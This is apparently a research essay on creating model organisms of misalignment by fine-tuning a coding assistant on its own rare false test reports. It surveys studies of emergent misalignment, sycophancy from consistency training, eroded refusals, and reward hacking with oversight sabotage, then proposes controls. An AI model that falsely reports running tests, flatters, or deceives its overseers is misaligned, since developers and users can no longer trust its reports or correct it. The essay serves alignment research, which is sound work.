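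Some methods add a further bias toward common outputs. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a technique in which the model grades its own attempts when given one of its correct answers. That answer is usually a common one, and the model gives higher grades to attempts that resemble it, so common solutions become more likely relative to rare ones. They prove that the ideal result of standard reinforcement learning preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded outputs, but that the ideal result of this technique can change it.

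Their experiments match the theory. In a task that required finding paths through a graph, models trained this way did well on the first attempt, but further attempts rarely solved anything new. When the researchers removed some of the easier routes, these models solved none of the problems.

Fine-tuning on an error-free harvest resembles reinforcement learning here, because its target distribution keeps the hits in their original proportions. The loss of variety would come from small harvests, repeated rounds, and any bias in the judge toward typical examples.

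### Self-training that nobody aimed at misbehavior

A model can also change when it trains on its own outputs without any filter for misbehavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* fine-tuned 108 model organisms with seven methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself, for example by choosing the output it is most confident in. Misalignment usually fell in models that exploited flaws in how tasks were scored, and in models with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that develops after training on one narrow kind of bad example. But sycophancy increased in about three quarters of the runs.

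The paper suggests that the difference comes from how stable the behavior is. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while exploits of a scoring flaw vary from one output to the next. Training labels from two sizes of model differed about ten times as much for exploiting flaws as for sycophancy.

In a control especially relevant to a harvest, the researchers trained each organism on a single greedy answer per prompt, with no selection. Exploitation of scoring flaws fell by 7.1 percentage points on average, while sycophancy hardly changed. This is consistent with the equation above, which applies to samples drawn at temperature 1. Greedy answers follow a different distribution, so training on them pushes the model in a particular direction.

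The paper also proves that choosing the highest-scoring of several outputs raises the rate of misalignment if higher-scoring outputs are more often misaligned, and lowers it if they are less often misaligned. A judge that scores outputs for false test reports meets the first condition by design. In the consistency methods, scores were nearly unrelated to misalignment, so selection by score explains little of those methods' results.

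Refusals weakened too. The average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. So if a researcher fine-tunes the coding assistant on false test reports and it becomes more willing to answer harmful requests, the researcher can't assume that the false reports are responsible.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a stronger effect over many rounds. In their main setup, the model answers a request that has a short, harmless phrase attached, and is then trained to give the same answer without the phrase. The updated model writes the answers for the next round. They used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially handled safely. On a separate benchmark of 440 harmful requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. In a version where the model trained on answers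 it had written without the phrase, compliance reached up to 73%. The researchers took these figures from the stage of training with the highest scores, and with enough further rounds the models produced nonsense.

In preliminary tests, training on harmless prompts caused the effect when the researchers had selected the prompts for the purpose, but not when the prompts were chosen at random. Ordinary programming requests may therefore be safe, but repeated rounds can produce misbehavior that the original model did not show and that no filter selected. Someone who harvests ten times in a row should test every new model for other misbehavior besides false test reports.

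### Self-written examples and borrowed ones

Most of the evidence is against the hope that on-policy examples produce a deeper disposition, if "deeper" means that the behavior spreads to new situations. The hope is that this disposition would be closer to what a naturally misaligned model would have.

Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. In each example the model answers a factual question, the user asks whether it lied, and the model answers truthfully. They trained one model with wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had given itself, and another with wrong options that it had never chosen in ten attempts. They then told both models to defend a wrong answer and hide the mistake. The model trained on its own mistakes confessed 5 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The model trained on options it had never chosen still confessed 48 points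 more often, and it was also much better at admitting to a hidden goal in an unrelated tutoring task.

Borrowed mistakes also did more damage. On questions the original model had answered correctly, the model trained on borrowed mistakes was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes. Chaurasia and colleagues used a single model and mostly a single random seed.

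In the same study, mistaken answers that GPT-4.1 gave 13% of the time on average worked about as well as those it gave 65% of the time. Both rates are far higher than 1 in 100,000, so the result may not hold for a harvest.

Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern with insecure code. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 57.7% of unrelated questions after training on insecure code written by Claude, and to 28.7% after training on insecure code it had written itself. A repeat with slightly different data gave 35.8% and 26.2%. GPT-4.1 had apparently written its code in reply to requests for teaching examples, but the training data paired that code with plain requests that didn't mention teaching, so even its own code was off-policy in the strict sense.

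Both studies fit the account of pushes on tokens. Borrowed text contains more tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so training on it changes more of the model. The narrower effect of self-written examples is an advantage for a researcher who wants an assistant that makes false test reports but is otherwise normal. A harvest of test reports may not be enough to produce a model that deceives in many situations.

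A narrow effect can also be hard to notice, because the misbehavior may appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. After GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code examples and 80% ordinary conversations, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of unrelated questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as code.

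Training a model on its own answers (on-policy training) reduces this problem for some models. After the trivia training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact training instruction 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on Qwen3-32B's. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1's rates were 2.1% and 18.4%. Qwen3-32B's were almost equal, at 15.1% and 16.1%.

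A coding assistant trained on reports from ten programming tasks could likewise make false claims mainly on similar tasks. Testing it only on different tasks could make the training seem to have failed, while testing it only on similar ones could make the behavior seem more general than it is.

### Whether the behavior lasts

A remedy that works on a model organism is informative only if other training would not have worked just as well. Many model organisms fail this requirement, because training them to talk like a pirate on ordinary questions unrelated to the misbehavior is often enough to stop the misbehavior.

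How durable the behavior is depends on how the researchers install it. It is most fragile when it relies on a system prompt that is always present, because the model can learn to ignore the prompt. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights makes the behavior more durable than using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Even the more durable model organisms lost about a quarter of their misbehavior, on average, before the pirate training had reduced their math ability by a tenth.

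Researchers trained many of these model organisms using the shortcut of giving the model an instruction, such as to claim tests it never ran, and then training it on the resulting text with the instruction removed. Some researchers expect on-policy methods to give more durable results. They argue that these methods disturb a model's other abilities less and make new behavior generalize better, so the behavior might also survive later training, but they have no direct evidence for that last step. Others doubt that text written under a different prompt is much worse, because they saw no such difference in a related experiment, but they consider the idea worth testing.

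The argument also applies only partly to a harvest, because it concerns training in which the model keeps writing new outputs and receives a correction on each one. A harvest is a fixed set that the model wrote before training began. The claim about generalization conflicts with what Chaurasia and colleagues found, although the sets they compared were also fixed.

Misbehavior that seems to be gone may still appear under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior. Misaligned answers almost disappeared under ordinary prompts. When the prompts asked for answers in the form of code, misaligned answers occurred 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that request. Model organisms could therefore seem more fragile than they are because researchers test them with prompts that don't trigger the misbehavior,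 although the pirate experiments did use prompts meant to trigger it.

A direct comparison would be practical if the coding assistant made false test reports about as often as GPT-5.4 lies about its tools. A researcher could train three copies of the coding assistant, one on harvested reports, one on reports it was instructed to write, and one on another model's reports, until each makes false claims in 30% of its outputs. All three would then get the same pirate training. The starting rates need to match because the behavior would last longer in a copy that began at 90% than in one that began at 30%, even if both lost it at the same pace.

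## When a rare behavior counts as a tendency of the model

A coding assistant that often makes false test reports after training on 200 of them may simply have learned to do so from those reports. It may also have had a weak tendency of this kind all along, which the training strengthened. If the tendency came first, the experiment says something about a model that people already use. The argument for a prior tendency is short:

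1. The assistant wrote the 200 false reports unaided.
2. What a model writes unaided expresses its dispositions.
3. So the assistant already had a disposition, or latent tendency, to make false test reports.

### What "unaided" covers

The first premise is true of each report if the researcher sampled at temperature 1 from ordinary prompts, because nobody wrote the false claim or asked for it, and the filter only picked it out. The premise is weaker if the researcher raised the temperature or searched for prompts that bring out the behavior, and false if a proposal model or an amplified model wrote part of the text.

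It is also false of the 200 reports as a set. If the assistant writes 200 reports and nobody selects among them, there is a 99.8% chance that none contains a false claim. Even in a single report, the model gives the false claim a probability of only 1 in 100,000, and the sampling software's random draw determines whether it appears. A harvested report is therefore evidence about the model's probabilities, and the argument depends on whether a probability this small counts as a disposition.

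The second premise is too broad. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so without a cutoff such as top-p, it can produce any string of tokens. The assistant could deny running tests that it did run, confess to deleting files it never touched, or answer a bug report with the first page of a novel. If a positive probability were enough to count as a tendency, every language model would have every tendency that text can express.

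### How philosophers treat dispositions

A glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the simplest analysis is that an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. By this rule, the assistant is not disposed to make false reports when it gets an ordinary request, because 99,999 times out of 100,000 it wouldn't make one.

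But the rule works badly when chance is involved. In *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, Vetter imagines an object with a 99% chance of breaking each time it is dropped. The object is surely fragile, but it isn't strictly true that it would break if dropped.

*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) gives another counterexample to the rule. A sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile, because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses. Lewis concludes that a disposition depends on the laws of nature and on the object itself, which must have some property that would help cause the result.

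A glass in protective packaging is still fragile, even though the packaging would keep it from breaking. Philosophers call the packaging a mask. A system prompt with safety instructions may similarly mask a language model's tendency to misbehave, so a low rate of misbehavior with that prompt doesn't show that the tendency is weak.

Safety training is harder to classify because it changes the model's weights. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can contain its own mask, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If it can't, as the philosopher Sungho Choi argues, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has lost the disposition to comply. His critics could say that the model still has the disposition and that the training masks it. Angell and colleagues make refusing models comply by adding a single vector to their activations, with no further training. This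 suggests that safety training leaves most of what compliance requires in place. That fits the critics' description better, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

An object can also seem to have a disposition that it lacks. In another of Lewis's examples, a sturdy styrofoam dish breaks when struck because someone who hates styrofoam hears its distinctive sound and tears it apart. The dish isn't fragile, because it doesn't break in the usual way. Similarly, some harvested reports may look like lies without being lies, such as the slips in which the assistant reports a planned test run as done.

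#### Dispositions that come in degrees

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, propose that an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. One of their examples is a concrete block that withstands almost anything but shatters if it lands on one corner at exactly the right angle. The block isn't fragile, because it breaks in too few of the ways it could fall.

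In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, the philosopher Barbara Vetter takes the idea of proportions further and drops the circumstances from the definition. In her account, a fragile thing is one that can easily break, and she contrasts "fragile" with "breakable". A single collapse proves that a steel bridge is breakable, but not that it is fragile.

One false test report proves that the assistant can make one, but "latent tendency" suggests something closer to fragility. A low rate doesn't rule out such a tendency, because even a champagne glass is rarely in a situation where it breaks. Vetter estimates that a fragile object might break in 70% of the cases where someone drops it but in under 1% of all situations. It counts as fragile because it breaks in more situations than sturdy objects do.

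### Four standards for a latent tendency

The loosest standard counts any observed hit as a tendency. It makes most sense for very serious behavior. If a model copied itself to another computer even once, that would prove that it can and that its training doesn't completely prevent it from doing so. Observing a hit is also far stronger evidence than knowing that one is possible. If a researcher fixes the criterion in advance and finds one hit in ten million outputs, the base rate is probably above 1 in 200 million, and almost any particular page of text is far less likely than that. But under this standard, a single report that mentions lighthouses is enough to show that the assistant has a tendency to mention them.

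A developer may prefer to ask whether the behavior will occur in use. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day, and at a rate of 1 in a million, every billion queries would produce about 1,000 cases. This is the right calculation for deciding whether to release a model. But defining a tendency this way has the odd result that a model could acquire one by becoming popular, with no change to its weights. The expected number of cases measures how hazardous a model is in a given use. That hazard depends partly on facts outside the model, just as a city's vulnerability to attack, an example Vetter discusses, depends on the defenses around it.

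Under a stricter standard, the researcher compares the behavior's rate with the rates of meaningless oddities and judge errors. Suppose the assistant writes ten million reports and runs the tests in half of the tasks. In the other half, 100 reports falsely claim that the tests were run. If 95 reports from the first half falsely say that the tests were not run, the assistant seems to make both mistakes about equally often, and the false claims need no special explanation. If only 4 reports do so, the false claims are 25 times as common as the opposite error. The researcher also has to subtract the judge's errors, so if 30 of the 100 are probably false positives, about 70 remain.

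Choosing the comparison is difficult. "All tests pass" is common in honest reports, and "I did not run the tests" may be rare, so familiar wording could explain part of the difference in how often the model writes each. A behavior could also be a tendency even if it is no more frequent than the oddities, because 5 deliberate lies could be hidden among 95 accidental errors.

Another standard puts less weight on the rate and more on structure. The false claims would be evidence of a tendency if they recurred across different prompts, if the rest of the output supported them, and if they became more common when the assistant had more to gain from them. Vetter similarly emphasizes variety, comparing Ann, who gets angry whenever anyone shouts at her but never otherwise, with Betty, who gets angry some of the time in many different kinds of situations. Even if both are angry equally often, Betty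 is more irascible, and her anger is harder to avoid.

A researcher could measure the effect of incentives directly by giving the assistant two versions of the same programming tasks. In the first, the user says that untested work is fine, and in the second, the user will reject it. Suppose the assistant produces 2 million outputs for each version, with 2 false reports in the first and 20 in the second. If the true rates were equal, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 8,000 experiments. The two versions need to be otherwise alike. Comparing fast test suites with slow ones would be less informative, because slow suites also time out more often, which could cause more slips.

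### One bad prompt or a small trace everywhere

A model that fails 10% of the time on only one prompt can have the same average base rate as a model that fails very rarely on every prompt. If users send every prompt equally often, both models produce the same number of false reports per day, so the standard based on use at scale treats them the same.

The single bad prompt resembles the weak corner of the concrete block. Under Vetter's account, an assistant that fails only on that prompt has hardly any disposition to make false reports. If the disposition is defined to include the circumstances, the assistant has a considerable disposition to make false reports in response to that prompt. A researcher can learn which description is more useful by changing the prompt. If the failures disappear when someone renames a variable, the behavior is an isolated weakness. If they continue with other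 programs whose test suites time out, the assistant has a tendency that depends on timeouts and will show up well beyond the original prompt.

A behavior that depends on one trigger can still be serious. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The trigger also led the model to give misaligned answers to many questions unrelated to code, but the model seemed normal otherwise, so a test on ordinary prompts would find almost nothing. A researcher who finds one bad prompt should therefore also try its unusual feature in prompts for quite different tasks.

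The variety that Vetter looks for is evidence of a tendency only if the behavior's rate also changes with circumstances in a way that makes sense. A behavior that occurs at the same tiny rate on every prompt has that variety, but so do typing errors. If the assistant makes false claims as often when they would gain it nothing as when they would save the task, the claims look more like random slips.

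### A lie that starts by chance

Suppose the assistant samples the word "passed", which had a probability of 1 in 100,000, and then adds that 42 tests ran in 3.1 seconds with no failures. A language model's next words depend only on the text so far, so it would continue in exactly the same way if a researcher had typed "passed" in its place. Although the made-up details look deliberate, they only show what the assistant does after it has started a false claim and are not evidence of why it started one.

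The text before the false word is more informative than the word itself. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that the tests are slow and the user won't check, the false claim follows from a plan. That plan may have started with an unlikely word, so the researcher should check whether similar plans arise in other ways.

The continuation can still be useful in a comparison. A researcher could insert a false "passed" into 1,000 reports where no test ran, and a false "not run" into 1,000 reports where the tests did run. Suppose the assistant corrects 60% of the errors that make its work look worse but only 5% of those that make it look better. That would suggest a tendency to leave flattering errors uncorrected, although ordinary writing habits could explain some of the difference. An assistant could have this tendency without a tendency to start false reports, or the reverse. The comparison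 takes only 2,000 outputs because the researcher supplies the rare word.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers didn't mention the security flaws, and nothing in the examples referred to misalignment. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 20%. The misaligned answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans.

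Several comparisons narrowed down the cause:

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Insecure code in reply to ordinary requests | 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code in reply to the same requests | No misalignment |
| The same insecure code, requested for a legitimate reason such as a security class | No misalignment in the main tests |
| Compliance with harmful requests | More compliance with harmful requests, but better aligned on other tests |
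| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil, with that instruction removed | Some misalignment, sensitive to the format of the prompt |

The results with secure code and the security class show that neither fine-tuning in general nor insecure code by itself was enough. The effect seems to have depended on what the answers implied about the assistant writing them.

Under the loosest standard, these results don't establish a latent tendency in the original GPT-4o, because it produced no misaligned answers. They don't rule one out either, because 100 samples for each of eight questions could include no misaligned answers even if the average rate were as high as 0.4%. Readers who tried a fine-tuned Qwen model the researchers had released saw nothing unusual at first, although about 5% of its answers are misaligned. At that rate, someone who samples eight answers has a 66% chance of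 seeing no misaligned ones.

The breadth of the change still needs an explanation. Examples of insecure code contain no views about enslaving humans, so those views must have come from the original model. GPT-4o could therefore already represent such views and write them down, but this doesn't show whether it was inclined to express them as its own.

### Whether easy training reveals a prior tendency

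Some researchers judge how strongly a model already leaned toward a behavior by how much training it takes to produce that behavior. Others object that an experiment that pushes a model toward a behavior shows little about what the model would do without the push.

In one of Lewis's counterexamples, which he credits to C. B. Martin, a device attached to a dead wire makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it with a conductor will find it live, even though it is dead between tests. Similarly, when fine-tuning seems to reveal a tendency in a model, it may have created that tendency.

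Even when training amplifies a behavior the model already had, the amount of training needed is a poor measure of how rare the behavior was. In the simplest case, where one word decides whether a report is false, that amount grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the false word. Going from 1 in 100,000 to even odds raises the natural logarithm of the odds by 11.5, and starting from 1 in 10 billion raises it by 23. A behavior that is 100,000 times rarer would therefore take only about twice as much training.

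It can also be easy to train a misaligned model to behave well. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o model misaligned by training on insecure code gave 0% misaligned answers after further training on 120 examples of secure code. If easy training proves a latent tendency, the misaligned model had a latent tendency to be aligned. That is plausible, since its earlier training had made it aligned, but it means that we can infer little about how a model behaves now from a latent tendency.

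#### Evidence from inside the model

The best evidence for something that existed before the fine-tuning comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's original training text, then proceeded as follows:

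1. They measured 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers.
2. They chose the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see which ones produced misaligned answers.
4. They kept the ten with the strongest effect and checked that weakening them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

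The feature with the strongest effect, which OpenAI calls the toxic persona, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. To think about how training generalizes, OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would act elsewhere. This would explain why training on insecure code for a security class did no harm, since a helpful teacher might write it too.

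Reinforcement learning gave a similar result when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers in narrow fields. The model became broadly misaligned, and in its reasoning it sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written example. The researchers therefore argue that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

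The starting model also mattered more in this on-policy training than in supervised fine-tuning. A version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary version, but safety training made no consistent difference when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples. They suggest that the model's initial behavior may matter more for on-policy methods. If so, training a model on misbehavior sampled from it could reveal more about the original model than training it on handwritten reports would, though nobody appears to have tested this.

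To look for shared components, Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They ranked each resulting model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how far each head moved the model toward misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the financial model's top five with the same heads from the original model cut its misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads left an average of 55.3%. The effect was smaller in the medical model, where the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% for random heads. Each percentage comes from only nine prompts.

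#### Objections to the persona evidence

A model that predicts text needs some representation of villains to continue a novel. The toxic persona feature shows that GPT-4o has one, and strengthening the feature shows that it can drive the model's answers. Neither result shows how often the feature does so when nobody interferes, so the experiment establishes something like what Vetter calls breakability.

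The interventions are also crude. OpenAI reports that strengthening the feature enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short. Weakening it almost eliminated misalignment after training on insecure code but was less effective after training on bad legal advice.

The three Qwen models may also share heads simply because they started from the same weights and had similar training, which could have led gradient descent to the same easy solution each time. Haseeb and Tahir caution that the direction they traced may partly encode style or content, and the medical model wrote all the answers they used to define it.

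Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can also leave traces that have nothing to do with the original model's tendencies. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 model organisms with those of the original models on the first few words of unrelated web text. It reports that an AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. The likely cause of these traces is overfitting to examples that all share one idea, and mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect. Two hundred false test reports also share one idea, so a researcher who finds a strong "test report" signal in the trained assistant shouldn't conclude that the original had it.

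False test reports may also not come from a villain persona. Wang and colleagues found that training on reward hacking in real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment. A more direct test would measure how active the persona feature is in the original assistant just before the false claim in each harvested report, and compare that with its activity at the same point in honest reports. If the feature is more active before false claims, something like a persona may be contributing to them. If it isn't, the false reports are more likely to be mistakes, or lies with another source.

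### Controls that separate tendency from filter

A researcher can fine-tune more copies of the assistant for comparison, using the same number of examples and the same settings. Most of the examples needed are already in the original pool of 20 million outputs.

For the harmless quirk, the researcher could collect 200 reports in which the assistant denies running tests that it did run, or examples of another equally rare oddity. The researcher could train another copy only on false positives, which are honest reports that the judge wrongly flagged. These tend to share the vague wording or difficult tasks of the real hits. A second team, given only a description of the behavior, could write another filter and apply it to the same pool. The researcher would then test all the copies on behavior that neither filter looked for, such as claims to have read files that the assistant never opened.

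| Control | Result that supports a prior tendency | Result that points to the filter or the training | Closest published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally rare harmless quirk | False test reports need fewer examples or spread further | Both behaviors are equally easy to train | PosteriorBench trained on harvested surface features, with no misaligned behavior for comparison |
| False positives only | No rise in false reports, so the real hits matter | False reports rise anyway, because of wording or tasks | Betley and colleagues' secure code; Wang and colleagues' correct advice |
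| Another model's false reports | The assistant's own reports work better at equal quality and variety | Borrowed reports work as well or better | Dubiński and colleagues; Chaurasia and colleagues, with much more common mistakes |
| Second filter | Both copies behave alike on new prompts | Each copy reproduces the peculiarities of its own filter | Apparently none |
| Behavior that no filter looked for | Other false claims rise, and the original already made them together | Only false test reports rise | Emergent misalignment; McKee-Reid and colleagues' reward tampering |

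No single row is decisive. If false positives have no effect, that rules out one explanation but doesn't prove the assistant already had the tendency, since the real hits could have taught it something new. Borrowed reports may work better only because their unfamiliar wording changes more of the model. If false claims about files rise after training, the assistant may have learned a general habit from the 200 reports.

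The original assistant's outputs are the best check on that last possibility. If, for example, 15% of the harvested reports also misstate which files the assistant read, compared with 1% of honest reports on the same tasks, then false claims about tests and about files were linked before fine-tuning. The researcher should count only misstatements that come before the false test claim, because the assistant may make later ones only to stay consistent with it.

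The researcher could add another control, modeled on Betley and colleagues' security-class comparison, by keeping the 200 false reports but changing the prompts so that the user asks for an example of a bad report. If a copy trained on this data stays honest on ordinary tasks, the original training worked through what the reports implied about the assistant, not just their wording. That would help explain how the training generalizes, but the assistant could have learned the implication during fine-tuning.

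None of the published comparisons on misaligned behavior applies these controls to examples collected at a rate of 1 in 100,000 samples. Each control would also need several training runs, because results can differ from one run to the next. Betley and colleagues used ten runs for insecure code and six for each of their main controls. Training on five sets of 200 reports, six times each, would take 30 runs. At 500 tokens per report and one pass through the data per run, that is about 3 million tokens in total, compared with ten billion for sampling the original pool.
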